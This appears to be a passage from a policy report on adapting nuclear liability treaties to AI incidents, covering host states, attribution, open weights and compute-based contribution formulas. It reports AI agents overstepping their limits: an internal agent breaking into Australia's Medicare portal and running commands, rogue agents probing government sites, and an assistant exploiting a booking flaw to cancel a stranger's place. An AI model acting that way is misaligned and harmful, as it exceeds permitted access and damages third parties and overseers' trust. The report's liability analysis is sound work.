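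Nuclear law has a generous rule for accidents that cause both nuclear and other damage. If the two can't reasonably be separated, all of the damage counts as nuclear. This is affordable because few accidents involve a reactor. Applied to AI, the rule could turn many ordinary software failures into claims on the fund, because so much software now contains or relies on some AI.

### Four candidates for the host state

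An AI system could have four plausible host states. Suppose a company incorporated in the United States trains a model in the United Arab Emirates and runs it in an Irish data center for a Brazilian bank. The bank's AI agent then disables payment systems in ten countries, causing a loss of €900 million. Under the invented tiers from the start of this report, the operator would pay €200 million, the host state €300 million and all members together €200 million.

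| Where the treaty looks | Who pays the €300 million | Reason for choosing it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's incorporation | United States | Its government can regulate the developer | Companies can move their registration |
| Training | United Arab Emirates | The model acquired its abilities there | Training can take place in several countries |
| Running | Ireland | Closest to where a reactor stands | Work can move between data centers in moments |
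| Deployer | Brazil | The bank chose the task and the agent's permissions | The bank could not inspect the model for defects |

The choice of test for the host state also affects the shared tier. The 1997 convention reserves half of that money for damage outside the host state, so Brazilian victims could claim from the reserved half if the United States were the host, but not if Brazil were. The ceiling on large contributors' payments does not apply to the host, so a big country could owe much more under one test than under another.

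States make the nuclear host pay because it licenses and inspects the reactor. By that reasoning, the best AI counterpart is the state that can regulate the developer. The place of incorporation is a poor guide to which state that is, since a company can change it with some paperwork. A treaty would do better to use the place where the developer's managers and researchers work, which is harder to move. The data center is the closest equivalent of a reactor, but its location is probably the worst choice, because a state like Ireland would pay for a model that ran there even if it had no say in designing or deploying it.

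### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent tried to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, failed, and turned to the Medicare portal, where it found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, deleted anything or kept its access.

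OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 84 days between the break-in and the warning. Two weeks after the warning, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent had opened public and non-public files, but that the portal held non-sensitive statistics and investigators did not believe the agent had reached personal information (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

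If a treaty modeled on the nuclear conventions had been in force, the host state would have been fairly easy to identify. OpenAI, an American company, had both developed and deployed the agent. The host would therefore have been the United States, unless the treaty defined the host by where the model was trained or running and that was another country.

It is harder to say whose courts would have heard the claims. Under Article XIII of the 1997 convention, only the courts of the member state where the incident occurs can hear them. A reactor accident occurs at the reactor, even if the fallout lands abroad. By analogy, the Medicare breach occurred where the agent was running, probably in the United States. Services Australia would then have had to sue there. Australia could reply that the incident occurred on the Australian server the agent broke into. But if the place of an incident is uncertain,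 the host state's courts hear the claims under the convention, so Australia might have had to sue in an American court anyway.

If an AI treaty let victims sue at home, and an agent did damage in thirty countries, thirty courts would apply different rules to one limited fund. The nuclear treaties accept some inconvenience for foreign victims so that a single court can hear the claims. The other members must normally recognize its final judgments.

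Very little of Australia's loss would have qualified. The convention's list of damage doesn't include someone reading confidential files, and a small test file is hardly damage to property. Australia's best claim would have been for the work of checking what had happened, calling in the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber intelligence agency) and securing the system. When Stone asked officials what this work had cost, nobody could say. The convention defines preventive measures as reasonable steps to prevent or limit damage after an incident, which might cover fixing the flaw but perhaps not the investigation. Since the agent had done little or no damage, Australia would also have had to show that the agent had created a grave and imminent threat, even though it had broken in almost three months before anyone in the government knew.

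Whatever the figure was, it would have fallen within any realistic operator's tier. Albanese later called the direct implications "minor", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Strict liability would at least have removed the need to prove intent or knowledge. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an AI agent cannot legally hold intent, so a prosecutor would have to prove the intent or knowledge of the person or company behind it. A victim claiming compensation under nuclear-style rules would only have to prove that the agent caused the damage. As of late September, no case about this kind of autonomous hacking had gone to court, according to Hall (2026) in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*.

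### One incident or forty?

The Australian portal was one of many targets. By the end of September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organizations about its agents' behavior. Because each tier has a limit per incident, the total compensation available would depend heavily on whether a court treated such a series as one incident or many.

Suppose one flaw in training leads a company's agents to break into forty systems over four months, and each break-in does €30 million of damage. The total is €1.2 billion, and the tiers are the same as before. If the flaw counts as the "same origin", the break-ins are one incident. The operator pays €200 million, the host state €300 million and all members €200 million, which leaves €500 million unpaid. If the break-ins are forty incidents, the damage from each is well below the operator's limit, so the operator owes the full €1.2 billion and the other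 members owe nothing.

The host government might still prefer a single incident. Under nuclear law it must cover any shortfall in the operator's insurance, so if the operator could pay only €200 million in total, the host would owe the other €1 billion. Victims and the other member states would want the court to count forty incidents.

The nuclear definition gives little guidance here, because a single reactor accident rarely looks like many separate ones. An AI treaty would have to choose whether "origin" means the training run, the model, the instruction that started the agent or the individual break-in. The model is probably too broad, since every accident a popular model caused would then share one liability limit. A narrower rule would group only accidents caused by the same defect within a fixed period, such as 90 days, though a court would still need evidence of the defect.

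### When anyone can copy and alter the model

In the Medicare case the developer admitted that the agent was its own, but that will not always happen. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the research lab Transluce found rogue agents targeting American federal and state agencies, and that some of the activity was "not clearly attributable to OpenAI".

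Open release makes attribution even harder. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download. An unknown user removes the safeguards, trains the model further on malicious code and runs copies on rented servers in several countries. The copies disable hospitals, and the damage is again €900 million.

Under nuclear law, an operator remains liable for material that leaves its installation until another operator takes it over, by written contract or by taking charge of it. A thief is not an operator, so theft does not end the liability, although claims for stolen or abandoned material normally expire within twenty years of the theft or loss. If the same rule applied to an AI model's weights, the original developer would remain liable for what strangers did with copies.

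This rule has some merit, because the developer chose to release the weights, knew that it could not recall them, and is the only party anyone can find. But unlike stolen uranium, which is in one place at a time, a model may have a million copies, most of them harmless. The user's extra training may also have supplied the dangerous ability. Many developers who publish weights are universities or small companies that could not insure against such a risk, so a strict rule might end open release. The table compares this rule with the alternatives (amounts in millions of euros).

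| Rule | Developer | Developer's state | All members | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the unknown user is liable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Developer stays liable and can pay | 200 | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Developer stays liable but has no money | 0 | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Shared tier opens without an operator | 0 | 0 | 200 | 700 |

The first row shows the result of copying Article II of the 1997 convention, which covers only damage for which an operator in a member state is liable. If no operator can be identified, even the shared tier pays nothing. The arrangement in the last row would avoid this, but it would spare the developer's host state most of the cost. A compromise would be to keep the developer and its state liable for a few years after release, then pay claims from the shared tier alone. The length of that period would be a political choice, because there is no obvious technical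 basis for setting it.

### Dividing the bill between several host states

Even when everyone involved is known, more than one company may be responsible. Under the annex to the 1997 convention, if several operators are liable and nobody can reasonably separate the damage each caused, victims may claim the whole amount from any of them, up to that operator's limit. The governments must then divide the second tier.

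Article 11 of the Brussels Supplementary Convention deals with accidents during transport, when nuclear material may be far from the operator's home state. The state whose courts hear the claims pays the second tier first, so that victims don't have to wait, and the host state then reimburses it. If there are several host states, each pays according to how much its operator contributed to the incident. In its commentary, the Nuclear Energy Agency considers this case unlikely and gives the example of material from two operators traveling on the same vehicle.

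AI incidents could normally involve companies in several states. If a court found that a developer in one state had contributed 50 percent, a deployer in a second state 30 percent and a cloud provider in a third 20 percent, their governments would owe €150 million, €90 million and €60 million of a €300 million tier. Each percentage point would be worth €3 million, so all three governments would have a reason to dispute the figures, and the companies would hold the evidence. Stone writes that AI companies have almost all the information that victims need, and cites a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company has petabytes of logs to work through.

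Even complete logs might not show how to divide responsibility. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI assistant to move him up the waitlist for a fitness class. The assistant found that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger. The man gave the instruction, the assistant chose the method, and the booking company had left the flaw open. If any one of these had been missing, the stranger would have kept the place, so there is no correct percentage for anyone to prove. If two containers of nuclear material leaked, experts could at least estimate how much radiation came from each.

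Channeling would remove the cloud provider from the dispute, because nuclear law treats companies like it as suppliers and protects them from claims. A treaty could then fix the remaining shares in advance, for example 70 percent for the developer's state and 30 percent for the deployer's. Fixed shares would be wrong in many individual cases, but quick and cheap to apply.

Article 11 would also need changing if victims could sue at home. Thirteen fairly rich European states can advance second-tier funds to one another, but Kenya might be unable to advance €300 million for damage a foreign company did to its hospitals. The host state would therefore have to pay directly.

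### Deliberate misuse and war

A reactor's operator remains liable for damage caused by sabotage. The 1997 annex excuses the operator from liability for damage caused by armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection, and normally for damage caused by an exceptional natural disaster, but it has no exception for crime or terrorism. National law may let the operator recover what it paid from the individual who meant to cause the damage.

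On this model, an AI developer would pay if a terrorist used its system to design a pathogen. Developers would object that a misuser may be an ordinary paying customer, whereas a saboteur has to get past a reactor's fences. That seems to me to support liability when the developer runs the model itself, because it can monitor customers and cut them off. The argument is much weaker for weights that anyone can download. Either way, an exception for misuse would exclude some of the worst catastrophes the treaty was meant to cover.

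The exclusion for hostilities is more troublesome. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* points out that Australia would have taken the same break-in by a Russian or Chinese entity for a deliberate political act, although nothing suggests that Washington or OpenAI ordered this one. If an agent from a rival power disabled a country's banks, its government might call the event an attack long before anyone knew whether a person had chosen the target. If a court agreed, the victims would get no compensation under a rule copied from the nuclear conventions. A treaty could apply the exclusion only when there was proof that a state had ordered the act. That would protect victims, but it would also oblige the members to pay for covert attacks that nobody could trace.

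### Military systems

The 1997 convention, like the Brussels treaty, applies only to installations used for peaceful purposes. The Brussels members promised separately that the host state will pay for a military accident, but the 1997 convention has no equivalent promise.

A reactor usually has one kind of use, but an army and a hospital can rent the same AI model. If the treaty excluded every model that armed forces use, it might exclude the most capable models and most of the risk. If it excluded only military uses, courts would need to know what the model was doing at the time, and governments would probably classify that information. The Lowy Institute's article describes a false AI-generated intelligence assessment that nearly led American forces to intercept a Chinese ship in 2026. Had fighting followed, the nuclear rules would not have covered the victims, both because the use was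 military and because the damage came from hostilities.

A promise like the Brussels one would suit AI better than an exclusion alone. The state that used the system would pay all the compensation itself, so the other members would not have to pay for its army's mistakes.

### Losses that are only financial

If an AI agent stops a payment network for three days, shops lose sales and firms miss deadlines, but nobody is hurt and no property is damaged. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and many legal systems restrict claims for it. The 1997 convention covers such loss only if the general liability law of the court hearing the case permits it.

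This matters little after a reactor accident, which usually involves contaminated land or people who have had to leave their homes. In a cyber incident, pure economic loss might be most of the damage. Suppose it makes up €750 million of a €900 million loss. If the court allows claims for it, they would exhaust all three tiers and leave €200 million unpaid. If the court rejects them, it would recognize only €150 million of damage, which the operator would pay alone, and €750 million of real losses would go uncompensated. So a state's choice of jurisdiction rule could decide whether the shared tier paid out at all.

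An AI treaty would therefore have to define economic loss instead of leaving the definition to national courts. It could cover interruptions of more than a day to listed services such as hospitals, electricity and payments. Unless it also required injured people to be paid first, claims from large companies might use up the money before a hospital's patients received any.

### Would a register help?

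Many of these problems come from having to identify the operator and the host after the damage. The nuclear conventions avoid some of them by having members file lists of their reactors, which members can challenge. Under Article VIII of the 1997 convention, a member must add a new reactor to its list at least three months before nuclear material arrives.

An AI treaty could set up a similar register of covered models. The company that registered a model would be its operator, and the state that listed it would be the host, wherever the servers were. Measuring each model's risk would be a separate task. Governments might compete to attract developers by listing their models on easy terms, so the treaty would have to say which state may list a model, perhaps based on where the developer's managers and researchers are.

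Models change much faster than reactors, however. A three-month wait would delay every release, and developers would have to decide whether each update was a new entry. Any threshold for inclusion would also soon be out of date. Even under the simplified procedure of the 1997 convention, a change to the categories of installations fails if one member votes against it. If none does, all members have up to 36 months to accept the change, and it takes effect a year after that. An AI register would need a technical body that could change the threshold within weeks, and governments would have to accept that this body could increase the amount they might have to pay.

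A register of released models would also have left out the Medicare agent, which was internal. Registering developers instead would solve this, since a registered company would be liable for everything it trained, released or not. But a small company with one dangerous model might stay below the threshold, and a large one might move risky work to a subsidiary.

Neither kind of register would prove which system caused the damage. Proving that would require developers to keep logs and report incidents promptly, and Stone argues that disclosure should be a legal duty. Australia's review after the breach recommended considering mandatory reports of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). That category is rightly much wider than what a compensation fund should cover, because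 a regulator also wants to hear about near misses. Keeping the logs would cost developers money and expose trade secrets and customers' data to investigators.

Developers in states outside the treaty would not be on the register. If the treaty adopted the nuclear conventions' rule that the liable operator must be in a member state, the shared tier of compensation would pay nothing even if one of these developers' models disabled hospitals in every member country.

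## How contributions for AI could be apportioned

Under both nuclear conventions, a state's contribution depends mainly on the thermal power of its reactors. This is a crude measure of danger, but it is practical because regulators authorize each reactor's output, nobody can hide a power station, and a licensed reactor cannot move. An AI treaty would need a different measure, and every candidate lacks at least one of these advantages. No such treaty exists, so the calculations below are illustrations.

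### Chips by location

The closest counterpart to reactor capacity is the compute installed in a country's data centers. Researchers often count it in H100-equivalents, a unit named after Nvidia's widely used H100 chip. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million.

Compute has some connection with risk. Developers need a lot of it to train a powerful model, and a faulty agent that runs in a million copies can do more damage than one that runs in ten. But the danger from a chip depends on the program it runs, whereas a reactor is dangerous however its customers use the electricity. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers. Google and Meta, for example, use some of theirs to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

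The location of chips is also a poor guide to who is using them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can use many of the largest systems through cloud services. If a Chinese developer rented chips in Malaysia, Malaysia's contribution would rise and China's would not.

Outsiders can check at least part of the compute total. Large data centers are hard to hide, though inspecting only the largest would miss most of the world's chips. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the roughly sixty giant projects on Epoch AI's list account for about 27 percent of deployed compute. Customs records fill some of the gap, because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan.

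China is the hardest case. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the available figures for Chinese systems as lower bounds. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into the country through 2025, about a third of its compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade statistics like these can show that something is wrong, but they don't settle the amount. The Chinese government would also have to admit that the smuggled chips were in the country before it could declare them under a compensation treaty.

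### Chips by owner

A treaty could instead assign each chip to the state where its owner is headquartered. That government can usually regulate the owner, which is the main reason for making a host state pay. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

But the owner of a chip is often not the developer whose model runs on it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Those companies are also American, so the United States would pay either way, but it would also pay for the risk created by a French developer that rented chips from Amazon. Some data centers have several owners, and a company could transfer its chips to a foreign subsidiary without moving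 them. Epoch AI has to estimate ownership from company disclosures and analysts' reports, and governments would want firmer evidence before they paid.

The places where AI companies have their headquarters can differ greatly from the places where AI supply chain activity happens. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, link companies with headquarters in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but activity on Swiss territory to only one. For Vietnam the figures are one and four. They write that neither connection alone establishes that a government has control. A formula for contributions that used only one of these connections would sometimes charge a state that could have done nothing to prevent the accident.

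### Revenue, models and use

A developer's revenue gives a rough idea of how many people rely on its systems, and so of how much damage a fault could do. If states contributed in proportion to their developers' revenue, the United States would pay nearly the whole bill. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic earn 91 percent of the combined revenue of those two American companies and China's six leading AI firms.

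If states contributed according to their AI revenue, governments could check the figures against audited accounts. But they would have to decide what counts as AI revenue, since AI also increases the advertising income of Google and Meta, and neither publishes by how much. Multinationals also know how to book their sales in whichever country benefits them. Worse, a measure based on revenue would leave out dangerous systems that earn nothing. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal tool, and a developer that gives its model away would add nothing to its state's share.

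Basing contributions on the number of frontier models would tie them more directly to the risk of catastrophe. But a simple count would give a model with a billion users the same weight as one with a thousand, and a developer could reduce the count by releasing one model with several settings instead of several models. Weighting each model by its training compute would help. Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the training compute in it. Under such a formula, they would be the only two large contributors, and each would have to trust the other's declarations about unreleased models.

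Domestic AI use would be a better replacement for GDP in the Brussels formula than for thermal power. A country whose hospitals and banks depend on AI has a lot to lose, and its companies create some of the risk when they give agents access to their systems, but most AI users there have no influence over how safe the models are. Use would also be hard to measure, because the best records are the providers' own logs, and a model downloaded to an office computer may leave no record at all.

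Installed compute by location is probably the best of these measures to start with, because outsiders can check it most easily. Compute by user would be a better measure later. Cloud companies would report which developers rent their chips, and each state would pay for the chips its developers rent, wherever the chips are. The companies already have this information because they invoice the developers, but they would not want to show it to foreign governments.

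The United States would be the largest contributor whether contributions were based on the location of compute, its ownership or revenue. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the compute companies have acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. The American share is about the same by ownership and higher by revenue.

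### Who could avoid the charge?

AI companies can shift work between countries far more easily than an electricity company can move a reactor. If contributions were based on installed compute, shifting work would not change any state's contribution, because the chips stay where they are, and contributions would no longer match the risk.

A company could lower its state's contribution only by installing its chips elsewhere, and it would have little reason to. Suppose the treaty copied the 1997 convention's charge per unit and set it to raise $10 billion from the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The rate would be about $530 per unit, plus an extra 10 percent that members divide by UN rate of assessment. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and a data center uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, so a 100-megawatt site could hold about 70,000 of them. The site would add about $38 million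 to the most its state could owe, payable only after a catastrophe. By comparison, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate in *The Compute Coalition* that opening such a data center a year late would cost more than $500 million over its life.

Production costs do not tie companies to one place. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, calculates that the cost of producing compute differs by only 12 to 20 percent across 85 countries, because most of the cost is hardware, which has much the same price everywhere. Lokshin finds that stable regulation and credible contracts matter more than cheap power. A small contingent charge might decide a company's choice between two almost equally attractive sites, but not many other choices.

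Governments have more to gain from avoiding contributions. In a $10 billion tier under the 1997 formula, each percentage point of the members' compute that a state holds would add $91 million to its contribution. China would save about $350 million by leaving 660,000 smuggled chips off its list.

A country's share can also change quickly when no one is trying to avoid contributions. World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At either rate, at least 60 percent of the compute in use is less than a year old. A country's share therefore depends more on the data centers it builds over the next year than on all the ones it has now. Members would have to update their lists several times a year, whereas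 a list of reactors barely changes.

Growth this fast would also make a fixed charge per unit unworkable. Liang's figures imply a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. That estimate may not be strictly comparable with Stanford's 17.1 million, but if both are roughly right, a charge set to raise $10 billion on Stanford's total would have raised about $26 billion by July 2026. Finance ministries would not promise to pay an amount that might double every year. The Brussels treaty is the better model here because it fixes the total and lets only the shares change.

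### Dividing $10 billion among a group of states

Under the Brussels weights, a state with 75 percent of the members' compute and 45 percent of their GDP would owe 0.35 × 45 + 0.65 × 75, or 64.5 percent of the shared tier. Under the 1997 formula, the same state would owe (75 + 0.1 × 40) / 1.1, or about 72 percent, if it also had 40 percent of the members' combined UN rates.

Actual figures give a similar result. The example below applies both formulas to the United States, China, the European Union, Japan, Norway, Brazil, New Zealand and Kenya, with an arbitrary shared tier of $10 billion. It treats the EU as one member, although its 27 states would pay separately.

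The compute shares come from Epoch AI's data for May 2025, in which the United States has 74.5 percent, China 14.1, the EU 4.8, Norway 1.8 and Japan 1.4. The table rescales them to total 100 percent, on the assumption that the other three states have none. The GDP shares use rounded values for 2025, such as $30.5 trillion for the United States and $140 billion for Kenya. The UN rates for 2025–27 are from the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024). The last column applies the 1997 convention's ceiling, a state's UN rate plus 8 percentage points, to an incident whose host is not the United States.

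| Member | Compute share | GDP share | UN rate | Brussels formula ($ million) | 1997 formula ($ million) | 1997 formula with ceiling ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 77.1% | 38.9% | 22.000% | 6,373 | 7,283 | 3,000 |
| China | 14.6% | 24.8% | 20.004% | 1,818 | 1,574 | 1,574 |
| EU | 5.0% | 26.8% | 22.219% | 1,259 | 726 | 726 |
| Japan | 1.4% | 5.5% | 6.930% | 286 | 217 | 217 |
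| Norway | 1.9% | 0.6% | 0.653% | 143 | 177 | 177 |
| Brazil | 0 | 2.9% | 1.411% | 103 | 17 | 17 |
| New Zealand | 0 | 0.3% | 0.302% | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0.2% | 0.037% | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 73.556% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,717 |

*Illustration only. Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.*

Before the ceiling is applied, only the United States and Norway would pay more under the 1997 formula than under the Brussels formula. Norway has more compute than Japan but an economy less than an eighth as large. Its government could fairly object to the higher contribution if most of its chips served foreign customers. The EU is in the opposite position, with more than a quarter of the group's GDP and a twentieth of its compute.

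The compute figures are too weak to base real bills on. Epoch AI's data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute, and it warns that a country's actual share could easily differ by 5 percentage points or more. A 5-point difference would change a country's bill by $325 million under the Brussels formula and by about $455 million under the 1997 one, which is more than Japan and Norway together would owe. If China's share were about 10 percent, as a newer estimate suggests, its bill under the 1997 formula would fall by roughly a fifth.

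### The money that the ceiling removes

After an incident outside the United States, the ceiling would cut the American payment from $7.3 billion to $3 billion. As in the nuclear treaty, nobody would make up the difference, so 43 percent of the nominal fund would go unpaid. In the simpler example with 75 percent of the compute, the figure is about 42 percent. To fill the gap, the other members would have to pay more than two and a half times as much, which would take China well past its own ceiling of 28 percent.

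The nuclear negotiators accepted a similar gap because they expected it to close. The United States has roughly a quarter of the world's reactor capacity, so it would owe about 25 percent and the ceiling would not affect it if every country with reactors joined the 1997 convention. With AI, new members would barely help. If every member of the United Nations joined and the United States had 72 percent of the compute, it would still owe 67 percent before the ceiling, and 37 percent of the fund would be missing. There is also little sign that compute is spreading out. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's figures, puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78 percent.

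The gap would also put more money at stake in any dispute over which state is the host. A reactor's location is never in doubt. But if an American company's agent ran on Irish servers and disabled banks in Brazil, $4.3 billion would depend on whether the treaty treated the United States or Ireland as the host. The American government would have a strong reason to argue for Ireland, and the company might too, if it expected the government to recover the money from the industry.

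Victims abroad would suffer most from a smaller fund. A reactor accident usually does most of its damage in the host state, which can help its own residents from its national budget, but an AI incident might do nearly all of its damage elsewhere. Many of the victims would then have only the shared tier once the host's tier ran out.

The 1997 convention also raises the ceiling in steps as the members' total capacity grows. If an AI treaty copied these steps in proportion to its starting compute, the total would have to grow more than ninefold before the American ceiling reached 73 percent and the gap closed. Reactor capacity could not realistically grow that much, but AI compute would do so in about two years at 3.3-fold growth a year. American negotiators would presumably ask for much slower steps.

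### Without the United States

If the United States stayed out, the two formulas would fail in different ways. The first two columns below repeat the calculation without it. The other two include it but exempt the three states with no compute in the example, as the 2026 nuclear amendment would exempt states without reactors. Amounts are in millions of dollars, before any ceiling.

| Member | Brussels, no US | 1997, no US | Brussels, three exempt | 1997, three exempt |
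|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | – | – | 6,373 | 7,283 |
| China | 5,569 | 1,408 | 1,818 | 1,574 |
| EU | 2,943 | 541 | 1,259 | 726 |
| Japan | 725 | 160 | 286 | 217 |
| Norway | 566 | 172 | 143 | 177 |
| Brazil | 168 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| New Zealand | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,288 | 9,879 | 9,978 |

*Illustration only. Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.*

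Under the Brussels formula, the tier would stay at $10 billion and the other members would cover the American share. China's bill would triple and Norway's would quadruple. Under the 1997 formula, the charge for each chip would stay the same, so the bills would change little, but the tier would shrink by more than three-quarters. China would then be the dominant member, and the ceiling would protect it instead. After an incident outside China, the members would collect only about $1.5 billion.

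Even that money would be unavailable for accidents involving American developers' systems if the treaty kept the nuclear rule that the liable operator must be in a member state.

### Exempting states without an AI industry

By contrast, exempting states without compute would cost very little. If Brazil, New Zealand and Kenya paid nothing, and the other states' contributions stayed the same, the shared tier would lose $22 million, or 0.2 percent, under the 1997 formula. It would lose $121 million under the Brussels formula, which gives more weight to GDP.

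The loss would be larger in a worldwide treaty, but still affordable. States other than the United States, China, Japan, Norway and the EU members pay about 28 percent of the UN budget and produce roughly a third of the world's GDP. If they all joined and none had any AI chips, exempting them from a $10 billion tier would cost $256 million under the 1997 formula and about $1.2 billion under the Brussels formula. Both figures are too high, because Britain, South Korea and several others have AI industries and would have to pay.

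Deciding which states must contribute would be harder for AI than for nuclear power. A country either has a reactor or does not, but almost every country has some AI chips. A treaty could exempt states below a threshold, perhaps 0.1 percent of the members' total compute. It might charge the other states only for their compute above the threshold, so that a state just over it would not suddenly owe a contribution on all of its chips.

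If only states with a frontier developer had to contribute, Norway could ask for an exemption despite its data centers, and Japan might too. Exempting both would remove another $394 million from the tier under the 1997 formula. Norway earns money from the data center business and could inspect or disconnect the servers, so its case is less reasonable than it would be if it only rented out space and electricity.

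### Four ideas of a fair share

These formulas reflect different ideas about why a state should pay. One is that states should pay for the risks they cause, which suggests basing contributions on compute or frontier models. Another is that they should pay according to their ability to pay, as under the UN scale. A third is that they should pay for the benefit they receive. Finally, every member might pay the same amount, since each has one vote and the same legal rights.

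The next table shows how the $10 billion would be divided under each principle alone, with GDP as a crude measure of the benefit of protection. For equal sharing, the EU's members count separately, which makes 34 states.

| Member | Risk caused: compute ($ million) | Ability to pay: UN rate ($ million) | Benefit: GDP ($ million) | Equal shares ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,712 | 2,991 | 3,885 | 294 |
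| China | 1,460 | 2,720 | 2,484 | 294 |
| EU | 497 | 3,021 | 2,675 | 7,941 |
| Japan | 145 | 942 | 548 | 294 |
| Norway | 186 | 89 | 64 | 294 |
| Brazil | 0 | 192 | 293 | 294 |
| New Zealand | 0 | 41 | 33 | 294 |
| Kenya | 0 | 5 | 18 | 294 |

*Illustration only. Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.*

Each government would probably favour the principle under which it paid least. The EU, Japan and the three states without compute would pay least if the formula counted only risk. The United States would prefer almost any other principle. China, although it is the second-largest AI power, would prefer risk to ability to pay, because its UN rate is high and American export controls have limited its supply of chips.

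The argument for charging states by risk is that those with the most compute can do the most to prevent an accident, and their companies earn most of the profits. An American negotiator could reply that people everywhere use the products of American data centers. If a Brazilian bank uses an American model to detect fraud, some of the benefit and risk belongs to Brazil. That is a fair reason for Brazil to contribute, but it hardly justifies moving billions of dollars of cost away from the country that can regulate the developer.

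Ability to pay has the advantage that governments have already agreed on a scale for it, though for another purpose. The UN General Assembly starts from national income, adjusts for debt, and gives a discount to countries with below-average income per person. No state pays less than 0.001 percent or more than 22 percent, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01 percent. Poorer countries would like this scale because it keeps their bills very small. Its drawback is that it does not factor in AI. Japan would owe five times as much on this scale as Norway, the EU's closest peer, would owe in the risk column, although the two countries host similar amounts of compute.

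If states contribute according to benefit, who pays most depends on how benefit is defined. If it means income from AI, the states with the big developers should pay most, and countries without an AI industry would support that definition. If it means protection from accidents, large economies should pay even if they have no developers, and the United States would gain from sharing the cost with them. Europe would probably object to the second definition, because it would pay $2.7 billion for risks that arise mainly elsewhere. But Europe also has a great deal of property and income that an AI failure could damage.

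Although equal sharing is the easiest principle to calculate, it is the hardest to defend for a sum this large. Kenya and the United States would each owe $294 million, which is about 0.2 percent of Kenya's GDP but only 0.001 percent of US GDP. The EU's 27 members would pay almost 80 percent of the total only because they are separate states. Equal payments would make more sense for a small membership fee to run the treaty's office.

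The UN divides its peacekeeping budget according to ability to pay and special responsibility. The five permanent members of the Security Council pay more than their regular rates. For 2025, the United States' share is 26.2 percent instead of 22, and China's is 23.8 percent instead of 20, according to the United Nations' *Effective rates of assessment for peacekeeping operations*. An AI treaty could add a similar surcharge for states with frontier developers. A surcharge as small as the peacekeeping one would still charge the United States far less than its share of the compute, so the members would have to choose between a larger surcharge and much larger payments from Europe and Japan.

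## How large a shared tier would have to be

The $10 billion tier in the calculations above was arbitrary. To choose a real size, negotiators would need some idea of what a catastrophe would cost. The nuclear treaties are a poor guide, because they provide very little compensation compared with what the two worst reactor accidents cost.

### What Fukushima and Chernobyl cost

By 29 May 2026 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had paid ¥11.69 trillion in compensation for the Fukushima Daiichi accident, according to its *原子力損害賠償のお支払い状況等* (2026). That is about $73 billion at the April 2026 exchange rate in Japan IR's *Tokyo Electric Power Company Holdings, Incorporated* (2026), which understates the dollar value of the payments because the yen was stronger when TEPCO made most of them. Decontamination accounts for ¥3.7 trillion. Businesses received ¥3.5 trillion, mostly for food they were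 not allowed to ship or that customers were afraid to buy. Individuals received ¥2.4 trillion, more than half of it for mental distress. The remaining ¥2 trillion was mainly for lost property and new homes.

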